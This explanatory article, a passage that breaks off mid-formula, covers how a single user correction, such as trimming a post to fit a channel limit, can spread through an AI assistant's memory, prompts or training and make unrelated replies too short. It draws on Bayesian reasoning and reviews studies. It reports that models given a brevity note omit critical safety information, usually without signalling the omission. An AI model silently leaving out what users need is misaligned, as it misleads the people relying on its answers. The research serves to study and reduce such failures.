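# Overgeneralisation from a single edit: how one correction can change an AI assistant's behaviour on unrelated tasks

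## What the failure is, and how a correction reaches later replies

Overgeneralisation from a single edit is a failure in which an AI assistant changes how it does other work after a user corrects one piece for a reason that applies only to that piece. It can occur in any language-model product that carries feedback from one task to the next.

For example, a user asks an assistant for a product update to post in a company channel with a 250-character limit. The draft is 900 characters long, so the user cuts it to 240 and pastes the short version back into the chat. The next day, the same user asks for a report on a service outage, without asking for it to be short. The assistant writes three lines that give the time of the outage and the number of customers affected, but omit the cause and the remedy, which are what people read an incident report to learn.

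A *correction* is any feedback on one output, whether a direct edit like this one, a spoken complaint, an instruction to redo the work, or a rating. Its *scope* is the set of situations the user means it to apply to. The scope of the cut to 240 characters is posts to this channel and perhaps to others with a similar limit. *Overgeneralisation* means applying a correction outside its scope, as happened to the incident report. *Undergeneralisation* means failing to apply it in a later situation within its scope, as when next week's post for the same channel is again 900 characters long.

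Users want some corrections to carry over to other tasks. Suppose the same edit also changed "Andersen" to "Anderson" because the draft had misspelled a client's name. The assistant should then use the new spelling in the incident report, the next invoice and everything else that mentions the client, without being told again. But the assistant sees both changes only as altered text in one draft, so it has to infer how widely each applies. A single correction is compatible with many scopes, some more probable than others.

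Assistants both over-apply corrections and forget them. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected corrections from real sessions with coding agents (assistants that edit files and run commands) and wrote 19 later tasks to which the same preferences applied. Agents using Mem0, a system that stores and retrieves notes from past conversations, still failed 57.5% of the preference checks. Many of those preferences were chores, such as cleaning up temporary files, which an agent can lose track of during a long task. A preference for brevity applies to every sentence the model writes, so it is probably easier to over-apply than to forget.

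Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of the problem in *RLVF*, which studied one-sentence feedback such as a request to leave emojis out of emails to one's boss. They found that a model given such a sentence in its input followed it even where it did not apply. They also sorted test requests by how close they were to the feedback. *In-scope prompts* are requests where the correction applies, such as another post for the channel. *Near-scope prompts* resemble those requests, but the correction does not apply to them, as with a product update for a newsletter with no limit. *Out-of-scope prompts*, such as the incident report, have nothing to do with the correction.

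A *one-off instruction*, which the user means only for the current task, also differs from a *durable preference*, which the user wants followed in future tasks, either always or under stated conditions. Even a durable preference does not fit every situation. A user may like short channel posts for years and still need a full incident report. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark built on the point that a preference can remain valid when the situation calls for setting it aside.

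### Four routes

A correction can reach later replies in four ways. It can remain in the text of the same conversation. The assistant can summarise it into *persistent memory*, the notes about a user that are added to its input in later conversations. A developer can write it into a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, or into an instruction file with the same purpose. Or it can become training data and change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

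| Route | Who gets short reports | How long | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the conversation | One user, in one chat | Until the chat ends or a summary replaces the old turns | State the reason, or open a new chat |
| Persistent memory | One user, in all chats or all chats of a project | Until someone edits or deletes the note | Find the note and change it |
| System prompt or instruction file | Everyone who uses the product, project or machine | Until someone changes the text | Edit the line |
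| Training data | Everyone who uses the model | As long as the model stays in service | Train again, or change models |

Training changes the model itself, while the other three routes change only what the model reads before it answers. The *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a memory component that adapts later interactions without changing the model's parameters.

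### The text of the conversation

A chat product sends the model the earlier turns of the conversation along with each new message. If the user asks for the incident report in the same chat, the model's input includes both the 900-character draft and the 240-character version. The very short version is the most recent evidence of what this user accepts.

Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, measured something close to this. The test consists of 100 everyday questions, each with two or three critical items that the asker needs in order to decide safely. For example, someone who asks where to put a generator during a power cut needs the warning about carbon monoxide. Five inexpensive models answered the questions, and two other models graded the answers. When the input contained nothing about the user's tastes, between 4% and 16% of answers lacked a critical item, depending on the model.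 When the user had called the answers too long in two earlier turns, the range was 22% to 55%. Two complaints about length are a broader signal than one edit made because of a channel limit, so the figures do not carry over directly to the incident report. They do show that feedback from earlier in a chat can make later answers omit critical items.

This route is the easiest to avoid, because a new chat normally doesn't include the old turns. ChatGPT can be an exception. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a setting called "Reference chat history" that lets the assistant draw on past conversations in new ones.

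When a conversation outgrows what the model can take in, many products replace the older turns with a summary, a step called compaction. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) puts the loss at about 83% of the information for each cycle of six-to-one compression, and notes that summarisers tend to preserve explicit directives. If so, "cut this to 240" is more likely to survive than the remark about the channel that explained it. But Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, warns that an instruction given only in conversation may also be gone after compaction. Losing the instruction would cause undergeneralisation instead.

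### Persistent memory

A request made the next day more often starts a new chat, and the correction can reach that chat only if it has been stored somewhere, such as in a saved note. Assistants write such notes without being asked. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists "communication preferences and working style" among the things Claude keeps, and Claude Code has a category of notes for users' corrections.

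In the channel example, the user shortened one post to fit the channel's limit. A memory entry has to be brief and useful later, so the model writes "prefers short replies". This entry leaves out the post and the limit, and presents a single edit as a trait of the user. Every later chat receives the entry, and a model that reads it before writing the incident report cannot tell whether it came from a firm request for brevity or from one cut to one post.

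In Cahyono's experiments, models turned specific remarks into general notes about the user. In one control condition, the user asked for a two-line summary of a local news article, and the model was then asked to note lasting facts about the user. GLM-5.3 Flash turned the request for two lines into a general note about brevity in 45% of episodes. In another condition the user mentioned, while organising a garage or planning a dinner menu, that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. The models recorded this in 78% to 100% of episodes, and one wrote that the user "gets anxious easily" and advised using gentle language, without mentioning the garage. The rates may be lower in ordinary use, because Cahyono's set-up asked for notes after every session, whereas deployed assistants decide when to save them. The rewording matters more than the rates for the channel example.

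*Voice Agents* (2026) uses the term *provenance loss* for cases where summarising or merging notes hides a statement's source, its time, or a later correction of it. Designers of memory systems know of this risk. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory layer from Huawei that sorts each correction into task-temporary, scenario-specific or long-term before storing anything, and *COUNTERMEM* (2026) gives each stored correction a field for the condition under which it applies.

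Once the condition is gone, the note can affect later replies without any visible sign. Cahyono placed the line "Prefers short, simple answers" in memory and asked the same 100 questions. The share of answers missing a critical item rose for all five models, from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Between 78% and 96% of those answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Most of the loss came from answers being shorter. Gemini's median answer shrank from 482 words to 38, and across all models and cues about the user, the omission rate differed by only 3 percentage points between answers of equal length.

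The models did not need to omit this material to keep their answers short. On the generator question, the same Gemini model fitted a warning about distance from the house into 23 words. It is still fair to say that a model which reads "prefers short answers" and writes a short answer has followed the preference. The models were also somewhat selective, cutting optional material more heavily than critical material.

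The harm to readers is less certain. Cahyono had another model play the user and form a plan from each answer. Harmful or uninformed plans were hardly more common under the brevity note (22% against 20%, a difference that chance could explain), because the model playing the user filled the gaps from general knowledge. But if an incident report omits the cause of Tuesday's outage, a reader can't fill that gap from general knowledge.

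In Cahyono's test, the saved preference kept between half and all of its effect when placed among 18 ordinary entries. Anthropic and OpenAI both state that a saved memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted, so the user has to find the memory itself. Claude lists its entries by topic, and an edit to one applies to every later conversation. ChatGPT offers a summary that may leave out some of what it remembers, so a user puzzled by short reports may not find the cause there.

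Projects, which group related chats, only partly limit the spread. A note that Claude saves in a project for channel posts stays out of other projects, but by default Claude can still refer to it in chats outside any project.

### System prompts and instruction files

In this case, a person generalises from the edit. Suppose the company runs its own writing assistant, and its developer sees the user's edit along with a complaint about long drafts. The developer adds an instruction to the system prompt to keep replies under 240 characters. After that, outage reports come out short for every employee, including those who never post to the channel.

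Instruction files work the same way, and their scope varies. Anthropic's documentation advises Claude Code users to write a correction into such a file when they find themselves typing it in a second session. A personal file covers all of one user's projects on a machine. A project file reaches every colleague who shares the code. An organisation can also install a file for all users of a machine, which individual developers cannot exclude. Rules can carry a condition so that they load only when the agent works with certain files. If the header that holds the condition contains a syntax error, Claude Code ignores the header and loads the rule unconditionally.

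A correction in the system prompt can affect many replies, but it is easy to undo. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 and removed it four days later. The limit did not apply to developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API.

### Training data and weights

Companies also collect corrections to train later models. Anthropic may train on a consumer's chats if the user allows it. Clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button also sends Anthropic the entire related conversation, which the company separates from the user's identity before using it. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts unless the user turns this off.

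*Fine-tuning* is further training that changes a model's weights. In its simplest form the developer shows the model a request together with a good answer and adjusts the weights until that answer becomes more probable. Corrections suit a second form, which works with pairs. The user's edit yields a request *x*, a preferred text *y⁺* (240 characters) and a rejected text *y⁻* (900 characters). From many such pairs a developer trains a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score *r*, under the assumption that

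P(*y⁺* preferred to *y⁻*) = σ( *r*(*x*, *y⁺*) − *r*(*x*, *y⁻*) ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The wider the gap between the scores, the surer the predicted preference. During reinforcement learning the assistant then produces answers, and the score serves as the *reward signal*: it determines which kinds of output the assistant will produce more often.

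The channel limit can enter the formula only through *x*. If the user typed "write a product update" and shortened the draft without comment, the limit isn't in the data, and the pair records only that the shorter update was preferred. The memory note lacked the same reason because it was lost in summarising, but here the user never gave it.

One pair among a great many barely changes the model's weights. The effect is larger when thousands of users shorten drafts for their own reasons, or when a developer deliberately trains on a single piece of feedback. Stephan and colleagues did the latter by having a model generate a set of examples from one sentence. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* points out that a tendency in the weights takes up no room in the input and, unlike a remark early in a long chat, does not fade as the conversation grows. Nobody can remove it by deleting a line of text.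 Claude users can keep a chat out of future training by turning off the training setting or deleting the chat, but Anthropic states that the data stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained.

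## Why one correction does not settle its own scope

Working out how widely a single correction applies is a problem older than language models. Psychologists have long studied it in people and animals, who have to decide after one experience with one thing which other things to treat the same way.

### Generalising from one example

In 1987 Roger Shepard published an influential theory of how far to generalise from one example, which he and Kannappan later restated and simulated on a small neural network in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. Suppose an animal eats an unfamiliar plant and falls ill. Other plants of the same kind will be poisonous too, but the animal can't tell from one plant how broad the kind is. Shepard pictured each possible kind as a region in a space where similar things lie close together. Many of the regions that contain the first plant also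 contain similar plants, but few contain very different ones. If the animal averages over all these regions, its expectation of poison falls roughly exponentially with distance from the first plant, so each further step of the same length cuts it by about the same proportion. The shape of this curve hardly depends on what the animal assumes about the sizes of kinds.

Next week's post for the same channel is close to the edited one, a newsletter item is further away, and an outage report is further still. A learner of Shepard's type would therefore make the same cut in the next post but mostly not in the report. This depends on how the learner measures distance. People tend to group such texts by purpose, but a model that grouped them by topic and vocabulary could place a product update right beside an outage report on the same product.

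Later psychologists replaced the regions with a list of explicit hypotheses, which can also include rules unrelated to closeness. In their standard test, the number game, a computer program produces numbers between 1 and 100 by a hidden rule, and the player sees a few of them and judges which others it would produce. After seeing 2, 16 and 4, most people expect 32 and not 12, although "even numbers" and "powers of two" both fit the examples.

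Bayes' rule describes how a learner should weigh such hypotheses:

P(*h* | *x*) = P(*x* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P(*x* | *h′*) P(*h′*)

Here *h* is a hypothesis about the rule, and *x* is what the learner has observed. P(*h*), the *prior*, is the probability of the hypothesis before the observation. P(*x* | *h*), the *likelihood*, is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. P(*h* | *x*), the *posterior*, is the probability of the hypothesis afterwards. The sum runs over every hypothesis *h′* on the list and makes the posteriors add up to 1. To judge whether the rule covers a new case, the learner adds up the posteriors of all the hypotheses that include it.

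### The channel example in numbers

Suppose the assistant takes the cut to 240 characters as a sign that the user has a rule about keeping text short. The assistant considers three possibilities, that the rule applies only on this channel, in all public posts, or always. For illustration, let their prior probabilities be 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.

The user would shorten a 900-character draft for this channel under all three rules, so the likelihood is 1 for each. Because the likelihoods are equal, the posteriors are the same as the priors, at 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The edit was good evidence that a rule exists, but it did not reduce the uncertainty about the rule's scope.

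The result changes if the edited post is a random draw from the tasks that the rule covers. Suppose posts for this channel make up 10% of the user's tasks, all public posts make up 30%, and all tasks make up 100%. A random example is certain to be a post for this channel if the rule is "short on this channel", but has only a 10% chance of being one if the rule is "short always". The likelihoods are then in the ratio 1/0.10 to 1/0.30 to 1/1, or 10 to 3.33 to 1. Multiplying these by the priors gives 6.00, 0.83 and 0.15, and dividing each by their sum gives posteriors of about 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02.

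This preference for the narrower rule is called the *size principle*. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) explains it through the number game, in which a player infers a program's rule from the numbers it produces. There are 7 powers of two up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so 2, 16 and 4 would be a strange coincidence if the program were picking even numbers at random. The advantage of the narrower rule grows exponentially with the number of examples, from about 7 to 1 after one number to about 364 to 1 after three. A second random edit that was also to a post for this channel would raise the probability of "short on this channel" from 0.86 to 0.95.

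Which calculation is right depends on how the example came about. Psychologists call it *strong sampling* when the example was picked from within the rule's scope, and *weak sampling* when it just happened to fall there. The channel edit looks like weak sampling, because the user needed a post that day, the draft was too long, and they would have made the same cut under any of the three rules. Strong sampling is the better assumption when a user chooses an example to teach the assistant, for instance by pasting a model post into a style guide. It also suits a log of corrections from someone who uses the assistant for many kinds of work. If such a user has made ten edits for length, all to posts for this channel, and had plenty of long reports to cut as well, the pattern suggests that the rule is specific to the channel. The same ten edits would not suggest this if the user had only ever asked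 for channel posts.

People do not apply the distinction very reliably either. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when he made strong sampling explicit, but still not consistently.

### What the user leaves unsaid

*Pragmatics*, the study of how listeners work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, starts from the assumption that speakers choose their words to be informative. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that modellers often express this assumption as strong sampling, in which the speaker picks the example or word from within the intended meaning.

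Speakers also leave out whatever they think the listener can already see. A user who has the channel open, with a counter showing 900 of 250 characters, types "cut this to 240" and does not mention the limit. A colleague looking at the same screen would understand at once. The assistant has only the text, so it may wrongly infer that the instruction applies generally, since the user would have stated any condition they had in mind. That inference is sound only when both can see the same things, and the user may not realise that the assistant can't see the screen.

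*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) bases a training method on the same gap. The training process has the information that the user omitted but hides it from the assistant, which has to learn when it is worth asking for.

### Replies the user does not edit

The assistant can learn about scope without asking, because replies that the user accepts are evidence too. In Shepard and Kannappan's simulation, the network had 20 inputs in a row, like tones of rising pitch. After training on the tenth input, its response fell off exponentially on both sides. When the experimenters later presented the ninth input without a reward, the response to it dropped sharply. One negative case next to the positive ones marked the edge of the category better than further positive cases could.

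A long report that the user leaves unedited can be evidence about how far the correction applies. Suppose a user who wants everything short would leave such a report unedited with probability 0.1, and a user with either of the narrower rules would always leave it unedited. With the original priors, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.015, which give posteriors of about 0.69, 0.29 and 0.02. This one report nearly rules out the broad rule, "short always". It doesn't help distinguish a rule for the channel from a rule for all public posts, because under both the user would accept a long internal report.

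The figure of one in ten assumes a user who diligently edits replies they find too long. Many people instead skim the report, put up with it, or fix it in their own document, where the assistant never sees the change. The table gives the posteriors for users who edit more or fewer of these replies.

| Evidence | This channel | All public posts | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit alone, weak sampling | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
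| The edit alone, strong sampling | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Weak sampling, then one unedited long report; user edits 9 in 10 overlong replies | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| The same; user edits 5 in 10 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| The same; user edits 1 in 10 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

If a user edits one overlong reply in ten, about 22 unedited reports provide as much evidence as one unedited report from the diligent user. This estimate is optimistic because it treats each unedited report as independent evidence. Someone who never opens the reports will leave all of them unedited for the same reason.

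A user's silence can also mislead an assistant that has already overgeneralised. Once it writes only short reports, the user has no long ones to accept. Suppose that users who want full reports complain about only half of the short ones. Each short report that passes without comment then favours "short always" by two to one, and five in a row raise the probability of that hypothesis from 0.15 to 0.85, even if the user was just too busy to complain.

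### When to shorten and when to ask

A probability does not settle what to do, because the two mistakes have different costs. Say that wrongly shortening a report costs 10, in whatever unit measures the user's trouble, and wrongly leaving it long costs 2. Let *p* be the probability that the correction applies to the report. Shortening then has an expected cost of 10(1 − *p*), and leaving it long has an expected cost of 2*p*. Shortening is the better choice only when

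10(1 − *p*) < 2*p*, that is, when *p* > 10/12, or about 0.83.

Only "short always" counts towards *p* for the outage report, so *p* is at most 0.15 in every row of the table. At 0.15, the expected loss is 8.5 from shortening the report and 0.3 from leaving it long. The assistant should write the full report, and it would take a very different prior to change that. But the five short reports that nobody complained about would raise *p* above the threshold.

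If the harm from each mistake changes, the same beliefs can justify the opposite choice. Suppose the next task is a post for a different public channel, which may reject anything over its own length limit. The harm from an overlong post is now 10 and the harm from a needlessly short one is 2, so the threshold falls to 2/12, or about 0.17. The probability that the rule covers this post is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, which is above the threshold, so the assistant should keep the post short even though the rule probably does not cover it.

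A high threshold for reports means some undergeneralisation, since a user who wants everything short will get at least one long report and have to correct it. The delay can be short, because an edit to a report is much stronger evidence than silence about one. Suppose users with the narrower rules would shorten a report 2% of the time, for some unrelated reason, and users who want everything short would do so 90% of the time. The second correction then raises the probability of "short always" from 0.15 to 0.89.

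The assistant could also ask the user. A reliable answer would remove all the expected trouble of the better guess, so the question is worth the smaller of 10(1 − *p*) and 2*p*. For the outage report this is 0.3, about a seventh of the trouble that one overlong report causes. Holding up the report with a question while the user is in a meeting would probably cause more trouble than that. The value of asking peaks at about 1.67 when *p* is at the threshold, and shrinks towards zero as the assistant becomes more certain either way.

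One answer can apply to several tasks, though. If the user will request 20 more reports, asking "Is this just for this channel?" could save up to 20 × 0.3 = 6, minus whatever the assistant would have learned anyway from later edits or the lack of them. The natural time to ask is right after the edit, while the user still remembers the reason for it.

Several research groups have built working systems that make this calculation. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort of answering it. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with the widest margins where answering took the most effort. A fixed confidence threshold does badly across such different tasks because the right threshold depends on the stakes, as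 in the example of the two channels.

Much of the practical difficulty is in estimating the burden of asking a question. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) counts both the interruption and the delay. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents whose many tasks compete for one person's attention. In that setting, an agent that searches for the missing fact itself leaves the person free to help with something else. In the channel example, the assistant might be able to read the limit from the channel's settings, which would explain the edit without interrupting anyone.

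*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds that acting without asking may be best when the user can easily correct the result afterwards. That favours long reports over short ones, because a reader can easily ask for a summary but has no reason to ask for the cause without knowing it was left out.

According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), users who have answered clarifying questions can feel better understood and accept answers that still contain unresolved problems. If so, when these users don't object to an answer, their silence is weaker evidence than usual that the answer is right.

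### Where the numbers come from, and whether models use them

The most obvious objection is that the answer depends entirely on the priors. Under weak sampling the posterior equals the prior, so a different starting guess would have produced a different answer with equal confidence. Shepard's finding that priors matter little does not answer this objection, because it concerns the shape of a curve over distance and not the choice between three named rules. A company could estimate priors from its records by checking how often users who shortened a post later shortened a report too. A language model's priors come from its training. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of work on inferring users' preferences, notes that models without specific training often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. "Everyone wants short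 answers" would be a similar assumption. Training on corrections may also favour broad changes for separate reasons.

The same objection applies to the list of hypotheses. The example used only three rules to keep the arithmetic easy, but the user might equally want brevity on phones, in anything customers read, or at the end of a quarter. A rule missing from the list has a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise.

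Language models also do not necessarily reason in this way. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to simulated users over five rounds, choosing from three flights in each. After each round the model learned which flight the user preferred, but not why. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly went from 58% correct after the first round to 81% after the fifth. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, stayed at 37%, little better than guessing, and most of the other models also improved little after the first round. Human participants also fell well short of the program, going from 39% to 47%. Gemma reached 76% when the researchers trained it to imitate the program's guesses, including its early mistakes, compared with 61% when they trained it on the correct answers.

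In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of these trained models. In the version that had imitated the Bayesian program, they could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers, and altering that internal state partly gave the model a different prior. So a model can acquire something like the reasoning in this section, at least for flights with four numerical features. It is still an open question whether that reasoning would carry over to the scope of a correction.

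In experiments with the number game, some models generalise too far and others too little. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that five models from 2024 and earlier generalised too far. When asked whether further numbers fitted the examples, Llama 3 8B answered yes 85% of the time, compared with 24% for people, and none of the models showed a strong size principle by default. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared models with the same published human judgments and found the opposite error in OpenAI's o1-mini. Shown a single number such as 15, people gave some credit to its neighbours and to other multiples of five, while o1-mini mostly accepted only the number itself. Its answers were closest to those of a learner that ignores priors and picks whatever makes the example most probable. Such a learner would apply the cut to 240 characters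 to that one post and not to later ones. All these models are far behind current ones, and judging numbers is different from inferring preferences, so the safest reading is that the direction of the error depends on the model and the task.

When Padmanabhan and colleagues listed the properties of each number in the prompt (even, a perfect square, divisible by 8), GPT-4o's judgments came to match people's. The model had already learned these properties but did not apply them to the examples until they were listed. An assistant may likewise have learned that channels have character limits and still not consider the limit as an explanation for the edit.

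Bayes' rule gives the same result whether the edit came before or after ten accepted reports. But *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning from a Bayesian point of view, reports that language models' predictions shift with the order of the examples in their input. A model could therefore give an edit in the most recent turn more weight than it should.

Better reasoning would fix some of this, but it could not recover the context missing from the note. When the model sees only "prefers short replies" in the next chat, it can no longer form the hypothesis "short on this channel". If it still allows for a rule about public posts, the remaining priors of 0.25 and 0.15 rescale to 0.625 and 0.375, so the probability of "short always" more than doubles without any new evidence. If it takes the note literally, that probability becomes 1. This is above the threshold of 0.83, so the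 model shortens the outage report, which is the correct choice by its own calculation.

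## Experiments on learning from edits and one-sentence feedback

In 2024, two groups began measuring how broadly language models apply a correction. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, studied edits made without a stated reason, like the cut to 240 characters. Stephan and colleagues studied one-sentence feedback that specifies the situation it applies to.

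### One preference for every kind of text

Gao and colleagues ran a writing assistant and a simulated user for 200 rounds, in a set-up they call PRELUDE. In round *t*, the assistant receives a document *xₜ* and writes a response *yₜ*, which the user edits into *y′ₜ*. The round then costs

*cₜ* = Δ(*yₜ*, *y′ₜ*),

where Δ is the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. A response that the user leaves alone costs nothing. The goal is to keep the total over all 200 rounds low, so mistakes made while learning count too.

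GPT-4 played both the user and the assistant. The simulated user had a hidden preference that depended on the document's source. In the summarisation task, the preferences were for news articles as stories for young children, Wikipedia pages as brief bullet points, abstracts of research papers as tweets with emojis, film reviews as questions and answers, and Reddit posts as second-person stories. The email task had four sources of notes, each with its own preferred style. The assistant saw the document but not its source. Before editing a response, the simulated user had to say whether it already suited its preference, because without this check it edited everything.

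The table gives the total number of tokens edited, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets.

| What the assistant did | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Learned nothing | 48,269 (957) | 31,103 (900) |
| Inferred one preference from the first five rounds and kept it | 65,218 (17,466) | 24,562 (1,022) |
| Inferred one preference and updated it every round | 57,915 (2,210) | 26,852 (1,464) |
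| Read five past edits of similar documents | 38,560 (1,044) | 32,405 (1,307) |
| Looked up preferences from five similar documents (CIPHER) | 32,974 (195) | 10,058 (1,709) |
| Received the true preference (oracle) | 6,573 (1,451) | 1,851 (243) |

For summaries, using a single preference for everything left the user with more editing than no learning. The version that fixed its preference after five documents had an editing total of 65,218, compared with 48,269 for no learning. That difference is uncertain because it is smaller than the standard deviation of the 65,218 figure, and the result probably depended on which five documents came first. The version that kept updating gives firmer evidence, since its total was about 9,600 higher than with no learning and varied much less between runs.

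Gao and colleagues suggest that an inferred preference moves the assistant further towards one style than it would go by default, so the user has to edit more whenever that style is wrong. For example, turning a bullet-point summary of a news article into a children's story probably takes more editing than starting from a plain summary. The five summary styles have little in common, so a preference that suits one will usually make the others worse.

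With emails, a single preference reduced editing. However, the inferred preference was closest to the right source's style for 24% to 26% of emails, and guessing among four sources would give 25%. The assistant had therefore not learned which style went with which notes. It more likely picked up something that suited most emails, because the four styles overlap and three of them include a preference for something short, clear or to the point.

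The harm from a note like "prefers short replies" would then depend on what else the user asks for. If the rest of their work is reminders and chat messages, the note may even save them trouble, and nobody will notice that it came from a channel limit. It would cause harm when they need something longer, such as the outage report.

### Matching a preference to its situation

CIPHER, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, stores a preference for each past document and looks up the ones that seem to fit the new one:

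1. A small language model turns the new document into a list of numbers, so that similar documents get similar numbers.
2. The assistant finds the five past documents with the closest numbers and reads the preference stored with each.
3. GPT-4 condenses these into one short phrase, and the assistant writes its response with that phrase in the prompt.
4. If the user changes little, the assistant stores the same phrase with the new document's numbers. If the user changes a lot, GPT-4 compares the two versions and infers a new phrase to store.

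CIPHER reduced the editing of summaries by about a third compared with an assistant that learned nothing. An assistant that knew the true preference would have needed only a fifth as much editing as CIPHER.

The stored phrase does not include the kind of document it applies to. The prompt in step 4 is for the user's "generic preference in terms of writing style and formatting", and only the numbers stored with the answer link it to a kind of document. A product that copied the phrase into an ordinary memory note would lose that link.

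Styles seem to have leaked from one kind of document to another. Late in one run, CIPHER described the user's preferred style for summaries of research abstracts as "Concise, conversational, and whimsical bullet-point summaries with emojis". The user did want emojis in those summaries, but the bullet points were meant for summaries of Wikipedia pages. In the summarisation task, 76% of the documents that CIPHER looked up came from the right source. Some of the errors involved Wikipedia pages on topics similar to those of a news article or film review. In those cases CIPHER matched documents by topic instead of purpose, a risk raised in the previous section.

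For emails, only 25% of the documents CIPHER retrieved came from the right source, which is no better than chance. Its large reduction in user edits on emails is therefore poor evidence that matching works. The 25% figure is also hard to reconcile with the finding that the phrase CIPHER used was closest to the right style for 47% of emails.

In *CUPID*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do the matching themselves by reading past conversations. Their benchmark has 756 histories, each with eight earlier conversations and a new request. In one, a researcher wants papers written with Dr Chen to stress classical methods and papers written with Dr Park to stress computational ones. The researcher, a simulated user, names the collaborator at the start of each conversation but reveals the preference only by complaining about drafts. When the researcher next asks for help with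 a paper with Dr Chen, the model has to infer which preference applies.

A grading model broke the true preference and the inferred one into short checklists and compared them. *Precision* is the share of inferred items that belong to the true preference, and *recall* is the share of true items that the model found, with half marks for partial matches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of ten models, with a precision of 49.1% and a recall of 64.6%. So about half of what it inferred was not part of the user's true preference in that situation.

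When Kim and colleagues removed all the irrelevant conversations, the same model reached 69.6% and 84.5%. When they gave the models the correct preference, nine of the ten scored at least 8.7 out of 10 for following it in their answers. The models therefore had much more trouble working out which preference held than following it.

The researchers also read 50 of the worst inferences from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, overgeneralised in 86% of its cases by taking a preference from the wrong situation. Llama 3.1 405B did so in 40%. In another 50%, it relied on the request itself or on common sense instead of the earlier conversations, which is closer to undergeneralisation. More reasoning raised the overall scores, but it also gave models more chances to misapply earlier conversations.

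Models did better when the relevant conversations came last in the history. Giving more weight to recent conversations helps when a user has changed their mind, but hurts when the latest correction was a special case, like the cut to 240 characters.

Replacing the conversations with summaries raised the scores of weak models considerably and slightly lowered those of the reasoning models. The gains were mostly in recall, so the summaries made preferences easier to find without making it clearer which one applied.

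*CUPID* does not test whether models recognise when no earlier preference applies, a limit that matters for the incident report. Every history contains at least one earlier conversation whose preference fits the new request. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones probably score higher.

### Feedback that names its own scope

Stephan and colleagues wrote the scope into the feedback so that the model didn't have to infer it. They used 100 feedback sentences, half written by themselves and half by GPT-4. One is an instruction to answer specific Python questions with only a code snippet and no explanation. For that instruction, a request to write a queue in Python is in scope, a question about good C++ libraries for trees is near-scope, and a question about the start of the Haitian revolution is out of scope.

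They tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, by comparing its answers before and after it received the feedback. GPT-4, or a simple rule where one would do, gave each pair of answers a score between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means that the new answer follows the feedback much better than the old one, and 0 means no difference. *S*_in is the average score on in-scope prompts and should be high. *S*_out is the average size of the score, ignoring its sign, on near-scope and out-of-scope prompts, and should be low. The overall score weights them equally:

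*S*_overall = ( *S*_in + (1 − *S*_out) ) / 2

| Method | *S*_in | *S*_out | *S*_overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Fine-tuning on answers that follow the feedback | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| The same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
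| Training on in-scope pairs only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

The prompt in the first row told the model to apply the feedback only where relevant, and the feedback itself named the situation it applied to. The model still changed its answers a great deal where the feedback didn't apply. Asking it to reason first about whether the feedback applied halved this unwanted change but also removed about 40% of the wanted change, so the overall score stayed almost the same.

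C3PO, the authors' own method, kept most of the wanted change and cut the unwanted change from 0.503 to 0.150. It turns one sentence of feedback into a training set. GPT-4 writes prompts to which the feedback applies and prompts that merely resemble them, and the researchers add unrelated prompts from a public collection. For each in-scope prompt *x*, the original model writes an answer *y⁻* and then revises it to follow the feedback, which gives *y⁺*. Training then minimises a loss with three terms:

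*L*_C3PO = *L*_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ *L*_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ *L*_SFT(near-scope)

The first term teaches the feedback through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way to train on pairs without a separate reward model:

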